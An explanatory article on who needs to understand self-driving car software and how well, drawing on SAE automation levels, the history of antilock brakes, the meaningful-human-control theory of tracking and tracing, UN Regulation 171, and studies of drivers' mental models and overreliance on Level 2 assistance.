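# Who must understand a self-driving car's software, and how well

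## What the driver of an ordinary car has to know

Driving automation uses sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving in a road vehicle. In its most common form, the software keeps a car in its lane and at a set gap behind the car in front while a person watches the road. The most automated vehicles are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, which already carry paying passengers in several cities. Some cars fall in between, driving themselves in certain conditions until a person takes over when those conditions end.

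Someone still supervises a self-driving car or helps it from a control room, engineers write and change its software, officials approve it for sale, and investigators reconstruct its crashes. The ordinary car gives a baseline for how much each of these people has to understand about the software, because millions of people drive safely without knowing how their brakes work.

### The driving task and the driving test

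In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided the driver's work into three levels. At the strategic level the driver decides whether to go, when, and by which route. At the tactical level the driver chooses manoeuvres, such as when to overtake, which lane to take and how fast to go. At the operational level the driver steers, brakes and accelerates, often making corrections so quickly that they go almost unnoticed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the levels as a stack in which each higher level coordinates and constrains those below. For example, deciding to reach the airport by six o'clock limits which speeds and lanes make sense, and the choice of lane determines how the driver steers.

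The British driving test shows how a licensing authority divides its attention among these levels. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the test, starts with a theory part. Candidates answer fifty multiple-choice questions, then watch video clips and click as soon as a hazard begins to develop. After that, they take a practical driving test with an examiner.

The agency mostly checks tactical skill. The theory questions deal largely with signs, rules of the road, safe distances and the behaviour of other road users, and the video clips test whether the candidate notices trouble early enough to respond. On the road, the examiner watches how the candidate uses mirrors, picks a gap at a junction and adjusts speed. The examiner also checks operational skill through parking, reversing, general smoothness and, in some tests, an emergency stop. The test barely covers strategy. For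 part of the drive the candidate follows a satnav or road signs instead of step-by-step directions from the examiner, but the examiner does not penalise a wrong turning if the candidate makes it safely.

A learner can pass the driving test without explaining how any part of the car itself works. The examiner asks two questions about the vehicle, which learners know as "show me, tell me". One possible question is how to check that the brakes work before a journey; the expected answer is that the pedal should not feel spongy or slack, and that the car should not pull to one side when the driver tries the brakes on setting off. Another is how to recognise a fault in the antilock brakes, and the answer is that a warning light comes on. Neither answer requires the candidate to know how pressing the pedal produces friction at the wheel. Getting both questions wrong counts as a single minor fault,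 and a candidate can pass with fifteen of those. The theory test also has a topic on vehicle safety, but it deals with symptoms and what to do about them, through things like tyre pressures and warning lamps. Some authorities now add questions on assistance systems.

### Three kinds of knowledge and a stopped fire engine

Suppose a fire engine has stopped in a motorway lane to shield a crash scene, and a car comes up behind it at 110 km/h, or about 30 metres per second. If the fire engine comes into view 150 metres away, the driver has roughly five seconds before reaching it.

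Now give the approaching car one of two systems. Ordinary cruise control holds the speed that the driver has set. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, while the human must supervise and remains the driver. Three kinds of knowledge bear on what happens next:

- **Operating knowledge** is knowing what the controls and signals do and how to respond to them.
- **Boundary knowledge** is knowing when the system works, when it may fail, and who is responsible for driving at each moment.
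- **Mechanism knowledge** is knowing how the system works inside: its sensors, code, trained networks and failure modes.

| | With ordinary cruise control, the driver knows that... | With Level 2 assistance, the driver knows that... |
|---|---|---|
| Operating knowledge | touching the brake pedal switches the system off | braking or turning the wheel overrides the system, and a symbol on the display shows whether it is steering |
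| Boundary knowledge | the car will not slow for anything, so all the braking is the driver's job | the car usually slows for moving traffic but may not respond to a stopped vehicle, and braking in time is still the driver's job |
| Mechanism knowledge | a controller compares the measured speed with the chosen speed and adjusts the engine's power | software in many radar-based systems discounts echoes from stationary objects, because signs and bridges return them all the time |

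Ordinary cruise control does not respond to anything outside the car. This limit has no exceptions, and a driver learns it the first time a slow lorry appears ahead. Because of it, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for the field, does not count ordinary cruise control as driving automation.

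Any description of what a Level 2 system can handle needs words like "usually" and "may", however carefully it is worded. SAE International defines a Level 2 feature as having only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, so the driver has to cover those it cannot recognise or handle. The driver therefore needs to know that such events exist, even though nobody can provide a complete list. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiation of vehicle rules that many countries apply, takes a similar view. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the rules for approving Level 2 systems, states that safe use requires the driver to have an appropriate understanding of what the system can do.

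A driver doesn't need to know how the system works, provided that someone who does has described what it can miss in broad enough terms. A driver who has only heard that these systems miss fire engines may not think of an overturned trailer, while one who knows about the radar echoes can work out that the trailer poses the same problem. But a driver who has learned to be ready to brake for anything stationary has the same protection. That rule is short enough to use in five seconds, and it still holds after the manufacturer replaces the radar with something else.

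In those five seconds the driver acts on a **mental model**, which is a person's own picture of what a system does and will do next. It may be wrong or incomplete. Even a crude model can be safe. "It holds my speed and does nothing else" leaves out how controllers and throttles work, but a driver using cruise control can always rely on it. A detailed model can be dangerous even when experience supports it well. A Level 2 driver whose car has stopped smoothly behind a hundred traffic queues has good reason to think that it brakes for whatever is in front. But in each of those queues, the system may have been tracking a moving car as it slowed down. The fire engine was already standing still when it came into range, which had not happened in any of the driver's earlier stops.

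### Antilock brakes: one new rule

Antilock brakes already put a computer behind a familiar control, the brake pedal. Hard braking on a slippery road can lock the wheels, so that the car slides and can't be steered. Drivers used to learn to prevent this by pumping the pedal, but with antilock brakes a computer prevents it for them. *About Antilock Brakes*, a leaflet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that a modulator reduces, holds and restores brake pressure independently of how hard the driver presses the pedal. If the antilock system develops a fault, a lamp lights up and the normal brakes still work.

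The driver only needed to learn to press the brake pedal hard, keep pressing, and steer. Pumping the pedal now did harm, because each release removed the pressure the computer was regulating. It also helped to know that the pedal might shudder when the system activated, because a driver who mistook the shudder for a fault might lift off at the worst moment.

In the early 1990s, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed drivers of cars with antilock brakes. About half of those in North Carolina and about 40 percent of those in Wisconsin wrongly thought they should pump the brake pedal. Public information programmes began in 1995.

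Antilock brakes performed very well on test tracks, but the early crash figures were disappointing. Kahane, working at NHTSA, compared cars with and without them, using 1990–92 data from Florida, Pennsylvania and Missouri and national records of fatal crashes for 1989–93, and found mixed results. In July 1996 the agency put off a decision on whether to require the system on light vehicles (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Antilock Brake Systems for Light Vehicles*, 1996). Fatal crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road also seemed to increase as cars moved to antilock brakes, and the agency set up a research programme to find out why. As part of it, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues studied how people brake and steer to avoid a collision at a junction, on dry and wet pavement (*Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*, 1999). Mazzae,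 Garrott and Snyder reported another part, a national telephone survey of what drivers expected from their brakes (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, 2001).

A 2009 NHTSA analysis covered a longer period, from 1995 to 2007, the years after the information programmes began. Automotive Fleet's *ABS Reduces Crashes by 6-8%* (2009) reports that antilock brakes had cut the overall crash rate by 6 percent for passenger cars and 8 percent for light trucks, but that their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

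The evidence does not establish that drivers who pumped the pedal were the reason for the missing benefit. The later figures come from years when the agency was already telling people the rule, and fatal crashes still did not fall overall, so either the message failed to reach many drivers or something else was also going on. One possible explanation is that antilock brakes let drivers keep steering. If a frightened driver turns the steering wheel sharply while the car's wheels are locked, the car slides more or less straight on. With antilock brakes, it goes where the driver steers, which may be off the road. If that is right, people could know the rule perfectly and still crash because the car now responded to their panicked steering. The survey is firmer evidence that roughly half the people driving with antilock brakes had not learned of a change that took one sentence to explain.

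### Levels of automation and where they apply

Antilock brakes and automatic emergency braking are Level 0 in the SAE scheme because they act only briefly and don't change the driver's role. Higher levels cover systems that continuously do part of the driving. The columns below follow SAE International. "Fallback" means the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can operate in.

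| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | n/a |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback user | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At Level 3 a fallback user may stop watching the road but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system can bring the car to a stable stop by itself. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road and in any weather that a typical human driver could manage.

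The important change comes at Level 3, where the car takes over the job of watching the road from the driver. SAE International calls the systems below that level driver support. From Level 3 up, it uses the term **automated driving system** for the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. UNECE makes the same distinction in legal terms. Level 2 systems assist the driver but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

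A level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One vehicle may offer features at several levels, so its driver's duties can change at the press of a button. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is for and what the user is supposed to do, not how good the feature is. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 2 system is negligent but is still the driver.

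"Limited" in the last column refers to the **operational design domain**, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The limits of a domain aren't always exact. A Level 3 system that needs clear lane markings may get across a short worn stretch by following the car ahead or using its map, but prompt the driver to take over if the next worn stretch is too long.

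Level 3 and 4 systems monitor the limits of their domain and will not run outside them. The SAE definitions contain no such guarantee for Levels 1 and 2. UNECE, which calls these limits "system boundaries" for Level 2, acknowledges that a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions and expects the driver to stay in control throughout. A Level 2 driver can therefore leave the conditions the system was designed for without any change in the display. The driver has to know some of these limits because the car may not detect them.

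Michon's levels fit this scheme well. Level 1 automates part of the operational work, and Level 2 automates all the steering and speed control in that work, though some Level 2 systems also start manoeuvres such as lane changes. From Level 3 upwards, the machine does both the operational and the tactical work. The definition does not cover strategic choices. On a generous reading of Michon, then, a person who only picks the destination still controls the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too low, because the car may carry out that person's plans through processes the person neither understands nor controls.

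### What the software does

The fire engine example can also illustrate a single pass through the software, which a car repeats many times a second. The description below applies to an automated driving system; Level 2 systems do a reduced version of the same work.

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produce raw images and distances.
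2. **Perception.** Software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds: a large vehicle, in this lane, 150 metres ahead, not moving. It also works out where the car itself is, often against a stored map.
3. **Prediction.** Software estimates where everything will be over the next few seconds. The fire engine will probably stay put, but a firefighter may step out from behind it.
4. **Planning.** Software chooses a path and a speed, for instance slowing down and moving over one lane.
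5. **Control.** Software converts the plan into a steering angle and a brake pressure.

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, divides the work in a similar way and adds the task of communicating with the user.

Engineers write some of these parts by hand and train others on data. Control is mostly handwritten, with equations similar to those in cruise control. Perception is mostly trained. Engineers run a very large number of labelled images through a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write down what a fire engine looks like. Prediction is now largely trained too. Planning varies more, from handwritten rules that score possible paths to networks trained on recorded driving. Some companies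 train one large network to go from camera images to a path, so the steps in between no longer exist as separate pieces of code.

An engineer can read a handwritten speed controller and say what it will do at any speed, but no one can read a trained network that way and list the vehicles it will miss. So people have to find the network's limits largely by testing.

### Why the mechanism can usually stay a mystery

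A driver doesn't need to know anything about the inside of a brake, for reasons that are easy to overlook because they nearly always hold. The first is that brakes behave consistently. The same push on the pedal slows the car about as much today as it did yesterday, and where it doesn't, as on a wet road, the difference follows a pattern that drivers learn. Within a few weeks, drivers form a mental model of the brakes that is accurate for nearly every stop they will ever make.

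The driver also sees within a fraction of a second of pressing the brake whether the car is slowing, and a soft pedal is often an early sign of trouble. Mistakes in the driver's mental model therefore tend to show up early and with little harm, such as at a junction at 30 km/h.

Antilock brakes still worked the same way every time, but they gave drivers much less feedback. A driver might go years without braking hard enough to set them off, and so discover a mistaken belief about pumping the brakes only in an emergency. Level 2 assistance is less consistent, because its response to a particular object depends partly on a trained network, and it gives even less feedback. A driver who is wrong about how it responds to stopped vehicles will not find out on journeys where none appears.

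Other people have the knowledge that the driver lacks. Engineers understand the brakes, and mechanics inspect and repair them. In many countries, a public authority also examines the design and the tests before giving type approval, which is permission to sell that type of vehicle. Because these people have checked the brakes, the licence examiner doesn't need to test drivers on the hydraulics. ITF describes the result as two separate regulatory systems, one for the people who operate vehicles and one for the vehicles. It concludes that neither suits a car whose software drives without human involvement, and that such cars need new rules covering the whole automated system.

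## Working out which people need to understand the system

Drivers do not need to understand their brakes because it is settled who needs to know what about them, but this is not yet settled for driving software. One way to work it out is to apply **meaningful human control**, the requirement that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its behavior be traceable to a person who can answer for it.

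The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics argued that having a human somewhere in the chain of decisions is not enough. For example, an officer who approves every target on a screen but cannot judge whether the targets are right has very little control. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the phrase into two conditions, tracking and tracing, and suggested applying them to cars. A group of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology took up the suggestion. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) brings together the group's work.

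### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the **tracking** condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. On the motorway with the stopped fire engine, those reasons include the driver's wish to get home, the firefighters' need to work without being hit, and lawmakers' aims in setting the speed limit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the driver, the road signs and the traffic laws as part of the system, along with the car, so if the software misses the fire engine and the driver brakes, the system has still responded to the firefighters' need.

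Tracking concerns what the system does, and in principle a car could satisfy it without anyone understanding how. **Tracing**, the condition that requires knowledge, holds if at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for what it does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), call this "a proper moral and technical understanding". Santoni de Sio and colleagues divide the technical part into practical skill and theoretical knowledge, and hold that the more a person has of both, the more meaningful their control.

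A driver who brakes for anything stationary needs very little theory, so that last claim overstates its importance. Tracing requires understanding what the system can do, which mostly means knowing its limits.

Someone other than the driver can have that appreciation. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) mentions drivers, occupants, designers and the staff of a back-up control centre as people who could meet the condition. The person who meets it can also be different from the person whose reasons the car tracks. For example, a taxi can go where its passenger wants while an engineer in another city understands how it gets there.

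Tracing requires the same person or group to have both the understanding and the responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how the two can separate. A manufacturer knows the limits of its system, and perhaps those of human attention too, but passes responsibility for accidents to drivers through its terms and conditions. The driver accepts that responsibility but badly overestimates the car, or overestimates how quickly a person can take back control.

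### Responsibility gaps

When something goes wrong under such an arrangement, it may be unclear whose job it was to prevent it and who should answer for it. Philosophers call this a **responsibility gap**, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could predict and control, and that a learning machine may do things nobody could predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later distinguished four kinds of gap. In the table's examples, a driverless taxi has hit a cyclist.

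| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | The error surprised everybody who had worked on the software |
| Moral accountability | People who can make sense of the system's behaviour and explain it to one another | Engineers can replay the crash but cannot say why the network missed the cyclist |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision | The authority that allowed the taxi onto the streets cannot tell the family what it relied on |
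| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | An employee who had seen near misses thought that reporting them was someone else's job |

Some philosophers deny that these gaps are real, or that they are new. That dispute matters little when deciding who needs to understand the system. Even if a court can always find someone to blame afterwards, the employee in the last row could have prevented the crash and did not, because nobody had made the duty clear.

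### Scoring the people around a car

To make tracing usable by engineers and policymakers, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, devised an "evaluation cascade". It is a table with four aspects:

- **A:** the exertion of operational control over the vehicle
- **B:** the involvement of a human agent
- **C:** that person's ability to understand and use the system
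- **D:** that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for the system

Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain the scoring, which goes as follows:

1. The assessor gives each person who might be in control a score for each aspect, on a six-point scale with 5 at the top.
2. For each aspect, the assessor keeps the highest score that anyone achieved.
3. Working down from A to D, the assessor compares each aspect's score with the result carried down from the aspect above, and carries the lower of the two forward.
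4. The number that comes out at D is the final score.

The group's example is a car that either a human or the software can drive. The car scored 5 for A and 4 for B, because it was easy to see that someone was operating it and who that was. It scored 2 for each of C and D. The final score is the lowest of the four, so the car received 2 out of 5, whereas an average would have given 3.25. Using the lowest score means that firm control of the steering cannot make up for a poor grasp of what the system does.

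In this example, a Level 2 car is coming up behind the fire engine. Its driver has eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but believes that the car brakes for whatever is in front. An engineer at the manufacturer knows that it may not. The company's terms make the driver responsible for everything, and the engineer agrees. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from the Delft group.

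| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C: understanding and using the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding one's responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car ends up with 4 out of 5 even though it is heading for a fire engine that its driver expects it to avoid. The error comes from step 2, which combines the engineer's score for understanding with the driver's score for responsibility, as if one person had both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn about this separation between understanding and responsibility. Taking the lower of C and D for each person before looking for the highest fixes the error. The driver, the engineer and the car then each get 1.

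The low score matters because the driver has little time. Stopping from 110 km/h takes about 70 metres of hard braking on a dry road. With 150 metres in view, the driver has to start braking within about 80 metres, which is less than three of the five seconds available. A driver who spends the first two seconds waiting for the car to slow down, as it always has before, has less than one second left to notice that something is wrong and get a foot onto the brake. Watching the road more carefully would not help much, because the driver saw the fire engine at once but drew the wrong conclusion.

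For a driverless taxi on the same road, it makes more sense to let aspect A record whether the software has firm control of the car, and to look for people from B onwards. If A counted only human operators, the taxi would score zero there, and taking the minimum would make every later score zero too. That cannot be right, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that people can have meaningful control of a machine without operating it.

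The passenger is unlikely to be someone who needs to understand the system, because she has no brake pedal and no duty to watch. This would be true even if she designed neural networks for a living and knew exactly how this one could fail. People who work for the company are better candidates. Suppose that an engineer has measured how far away the software recognises stationary vehicles, and that a manager decides whether the taxis may use motorways. If the manager understands the engineer's result and answers for the decision, the taxi can meet the tracing condition even if nobody in the car knows anything about the software. If the result never reached the manager, understanding and responsibility are split between two people in the company, just as they are split between manufacturer and driver.

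### When the person who knows is not the person who acts

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert, Johnsen and George list several causes, including faulty sensors connected to a new automatic control system, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know that the system was on board. The people who knew about it were on the ground rather than at the controls.

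People who understand the system may also not have time to use what they know. The same chapter cites research in which drivers needed from 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. Someone at the slow end of that range could know about radar and fire engines and still crash. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* reviews accidents with partially automated cars and identifies a mismatch between people's responsibility and their ability to fulfil the role. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame for something they could not control, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

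The problem is harder when nobody knows enough. Suppose one engineer knows the software sometimes recognises a stopped lorry only 50 metres away, and a colleague on another team knows the car needs at least 70 metres to stop from motorway speed. Both are experts who would score well on understanding, and neither has made a mistake. But neither knows both facts, so neither realises that the car may be unable to stop in time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a group to meet the tracing condition, but this helps only if its members tell each other what they know. There may also be relevant facts about trained networks that nobody has discovered.

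The cascade offers a partial answer, because it scores the weakest link instead of the average. An assessor who treats the passing of information between the two teams as a link would give it a low score, however good the teams are. But the scores are subjective, and an assessor has to suspect that a link exists before scoring it. The theory also sets no minimum score, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues say it is beyond the theory's scope to decide how much control a person must have before we can hold them responsible.

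A more practical remedy is to give the duty to a named person. Someone at the company would have to combine the two teams' findings before the car goes on sale and sign a statement of what the car can and cannot stop for. Without such an assignment, a necessary job can remain undone for years. In the Delft group's discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, the examiners complained that no one is, or feels, responsible for making sure that buyers understand the assistance systems in their cars. Some wanted drivers to learn through experience, but that leaves open who is responsible for the car until they have. Naming a person can also go wrong if the company requires their signature but gives them no access to the test results and no power to delay the launch, because they then become another person blamed for failures they could do little to prevent.

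### Feeling responsible, feeling in control

Drivers of Level 2 cars still have the most immediate duty, and the Delft researchers have tried to find out how well these drivers meet the tracing condition in practice. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with Tesla owners. The owners had access to Autopilot, Tesla's standard Level 2 system, and to Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access version that also made turns and changed lanes on roads other than motorways.

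Tesla had told these owners to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to act and accept responsibility, and the researchers used those instructions as their criteria for tracing. The drivers were clear about responsibility. Nineteen said they kept control and responsibility, and one expected to lose in court after blaming Autopilot. Their behaviour varied more. Thirty-nine described driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, and some rested a hand on the wheel only to stop the car's reminders. Several were less alert and less ready to intervene with Autopilot than with the Beta because they trusted Autopilot more. One described being "hyper aware" with the Beta.

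These accounts come from enthusiasts whom the researchers found largely through Tesla groups on social media, so other owners may well behave differently. A more basic limit is that the study counted drivers as knowledgeable if they knew to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, a standard the misinformed driver behind the fire engine would meet. Experiments on drivers' mental models address more directly whether drivers know what their car fails to detect.

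*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, looked at whether drivers felt safe when the car did not do what they wanted. Usually they did not, but they felt safe anyway in seven instances involving braking and four involving lane changes. Some had a good reason. One driver described a form of control, keeping a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another felt safe without describing any control, and was impressed that Autopilot kept choosing lanes that had not looked faster but turned out to be.

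*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared such feelings with measured behaviour. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from the university community, drove in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming the other way. Each participant drove once without assistance and then eight times with it, in two modes. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the software turned the wheel together, each sensing the other's force. In "traded control", the software steered until the driver pushed against the wheel, then gave way completely and resumed about a second after the driver let go.

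In every assisted drive, the software steered the car towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit the rider unless the participant intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such errors and that they would need to step in. After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control and that the car understood their intentions.

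Drivers reacted faster with shared control and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. They also tended to report more control in that mode, which suggests that drivers' sense of control can match how well they respond. But across all the drives, after adjusting for the mode, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They considered complacency as an explanation, but it fits badly with the comparison between modes, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. They also suggest that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, and that turning the wheel further may make them feel more in control.

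The link between slow reactions and a sense of control could be a false alarm. The researchers tested fifteen predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and with that many tests the odds of at least one false alarm are roughly even. They confirmed only one prediction, and that link was stronger. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

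The car's software followed a pre-recorded path with fixed settings and could not adapt to the driver, yet a steering wheel that resisted less made drivers feel better understood. George and colleagues warn that drivers may likewise report having control when their actual ability to affect the outcome is limited, although the experiment did not measure that ability separately. They also found that participants felt responsible in both modes, apparently because someone had told them they were.

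A high score for aspect D is easy to produce, since a sentence in the instructions may be enough. Aspect C is much harder to raise, and asking drivers how well they understand the car, or how much in control they feel, measures it poorly. An assessor has to find out what drivers expect the car to do and whether they can act in time when it does something else.

### Four questions for any role

The two conditions and the problems with them reduce to four questions about any person connected with the car: what the person must decide, how many seconds they have to decide it, what information they base the decision on, and who else could make it. The table gives the answers for three of the people in the fire engine example.

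| | Driver of the Level 2 car | Passenger in the driverless taxi | Manager who decides whether the taxis may use motorways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to brake | Whether to take the ride, and where to | Whether the software is good enough at stopping for stationary vehicles |
| Time | Under three seconds | As long as the passenger likes | Weeks or months |
| Information | The view ahead, plus a belief about what the car will do | The company's assurances | Test results, and engineers who can explain them |
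| Who else could decide | Nobody in time | For the ride, nobody; for its safety, the company and the authorities | A more senior manager, or a public authority |

How much time people have to act largely determines what form their knowledge must take. The manager can ask an engineer and wait for another test. The driver can use only what they already know when the fire engine appears, so that knowledge must be short and correct, and someone else must have been responsible for teaching it.

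Asking the last question can also show that training is the wrong remedy. If the software could detect the fire engine and brake in time, or if the manufacturer could keep people from using the system on roads where it misses such obstacles, the decision would no longer depend on what a driver believes during those three seconds. Some of the knowledge needed for safety would then have to come from the engineers who made the change instead of the driver.

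## Supervising a driver-assistance system

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch both the road and the software, which is steering and controlling the speed and may not do what the driver would. A driver who approaches the stopped fire engine and waits to see whether the car will slow down uses up part of the three seconds available.

Drivers are safer if they brake themselves, whatever the car seems to be doing. The harder problem is getting them to do it after the car has braked for traffic by itself for months.

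### Failures with and without a warning

UN Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to alert the driver to problems its software detects, but the software cannot detect every problem. UNECE uses the words "aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet, including the requirement to detect when it has reached its limits. If the system cannot detect a limit, the manufacturer must document it and convince the approval authority that the system still operates safely.

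| What goes wrong | What the car does | What the driver has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt blocks a sensor, and the software detects it | Withdraws the affected assistance safely and shows a failure signal | The signal |
| The car approaches or passes a limit that it can detect | Informs the driver ahead of time if it detects the limit coming, and stops assisting once past it | The message |
| The car passes a limit that it cannot detect | Carries on as before | The road, and what the driver already knows |
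| The software misses a stopped vehicle | Carries on as before | The road, and what the driver already knows |

In the last two cases the display still shows that the system is active. Under the regulation's definitions, "active" means that the system is assisting and has not detected that it is outside its limits. A driver who takes the symbol to mean that the software has recognised a particular obstacle, such as the fire engine, has misread it.

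As a backup, the regulation requires every car with a Level 2 system to have automatic emergency braking, which the Level 2 system may not suppress. But emergency braking also can't respond to an obstacle it hasn't detected.

Correcting a failure is physically easy. Turning the wheel against the system may take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The effects of the pedals are less obvious. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control turns off until the driver reactivates it, but if the driver overrides it with the accelerator, it resumes by itself. A driver who confuses the two may brake for an obstacle, steer around it, and then wrongly expect the car to control its speed.

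### What manufacturers have to tell drivers

Paragraph 5.6 of the regulation lists what a manufacturer must explain to drivers, in addition to supplying the user manual. The information must be free, easy to find and understandable to people without technical training, and it can come as documents, videos or web pages. The items fall into the three kinds of knowledge as follows.

| Kind of knowledge | What paragraph 5.6 requires |
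|---|---|
| Operating knowledge | How to switch the system on and off and how to override it; its modes and how it moves between them; what the status display, messages and signals mean; how it detects an inattentive driver; how to manage privacy |
| Boundary knowledge | The driver's responsibilities and the appropriate use of the system; how, and how far, it assists; its capabilities, limitations and boundaries; what the car does on reaching or exceeding a boundary; system failures; any switch to another assistance system or an automated one |
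| Mechanism knowledge | Nothing |

A few of these items could fit in another category. A statement in the manual that a camera follows the driver's eyes, for instance, explains some of the mechanism. But no item requires the manufacturer to explain how the software recognises a vehicle or why it might miss one.

Some evidence suggests that drivers lose little by this. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, describes a 2019 experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues with people who had never used driver assistance. Those who learned how the sensors work and how far they reach were no better than the others at deciding when they would need to take over, probably because they found it hard to remember the explanation and apply it as traffic changed. One experiment cannot rule out a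 small benefit, but the result fits the fire engine example, where a short rule is quicker to use than knowledge of radar echoes.

"Capabilities and limitations" is the item most likely to become too long. To test what drivers knew, DeGuzman used owner's manuals and earlier questionnaires to compile 51 items on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and 38 on lane keeping. If a manufacturer put all 89 on its website, the information would be accurate, but few drivers would remember much of it.

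The regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what the system can do, but it sets no requirements for drivers. UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

### What owners believe

Level 2 assistance is now common in new cars. China's industry ministry reported that cars with combined driver-assistance functions made up 70 percent of new passenger car sales there this year (Zhang, 2026, *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role*). Most of these buyers presumably didn't choose their car for its software.

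Older surveys found that drivers knew very little about adaptive cruise control. DeGuzman cites a 2008 survey in which 72 percent of drivers whose cars had the system were unaware of its limitations, and a 2016 survey in which only 17 percent of respondents, owners and non-owners together, correctly answered a question about what it does.

DeGuzman's own survey, which ran from April 2020 to January 2021, covered 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping and 262 people who had never used either, all living in the United States or Canada. Participants judged whether statements about the systems were true and which situations would cause the systems difficulty, and rated their confidence in each answer. DeGuzman marked the owners' answers against the manual for their own car, but still counted common limitations, such as difficulty detecting stopped vehicles, when the manual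 left them out. Experience with the systems was not associated with better knowledge of what they could and could not do.

Rare failures are hard to learn from. In a hypothetical example, a system fails to brake in one of every 1,000 encounters with stopped traffic, and each driver has ten such encounters a week. About 59 percent of drivers would go a year without seeing a failure, but 100,000 cars would have about 1,000 failures a week. A driver who saw none would have real evidence that the car brakes for stopped traffic, even though the manufacturer could have a serious problem.

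Experience may also raise people's confidence more reliably than their knowledge. DeGuzman describes a 2022 study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey of people who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control. After six months, they were clearly more confident that they knew the system's limitations. Their scores on a knowledge test were also higher, but that difference was only marginally significant.

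The better a system works, the more the driver trusts it to keep working and the less closely the driver supervises it, a danger UNECE calls **overreliance**. This is consistent with interviews by Suryana and colleagues, in which some Tesla owners were less alert with Autopilot than with the rougher Full Self-Driving Beta. Better software can therefore make failures rarer but more dangerous when they happen. Whether the car becomes safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

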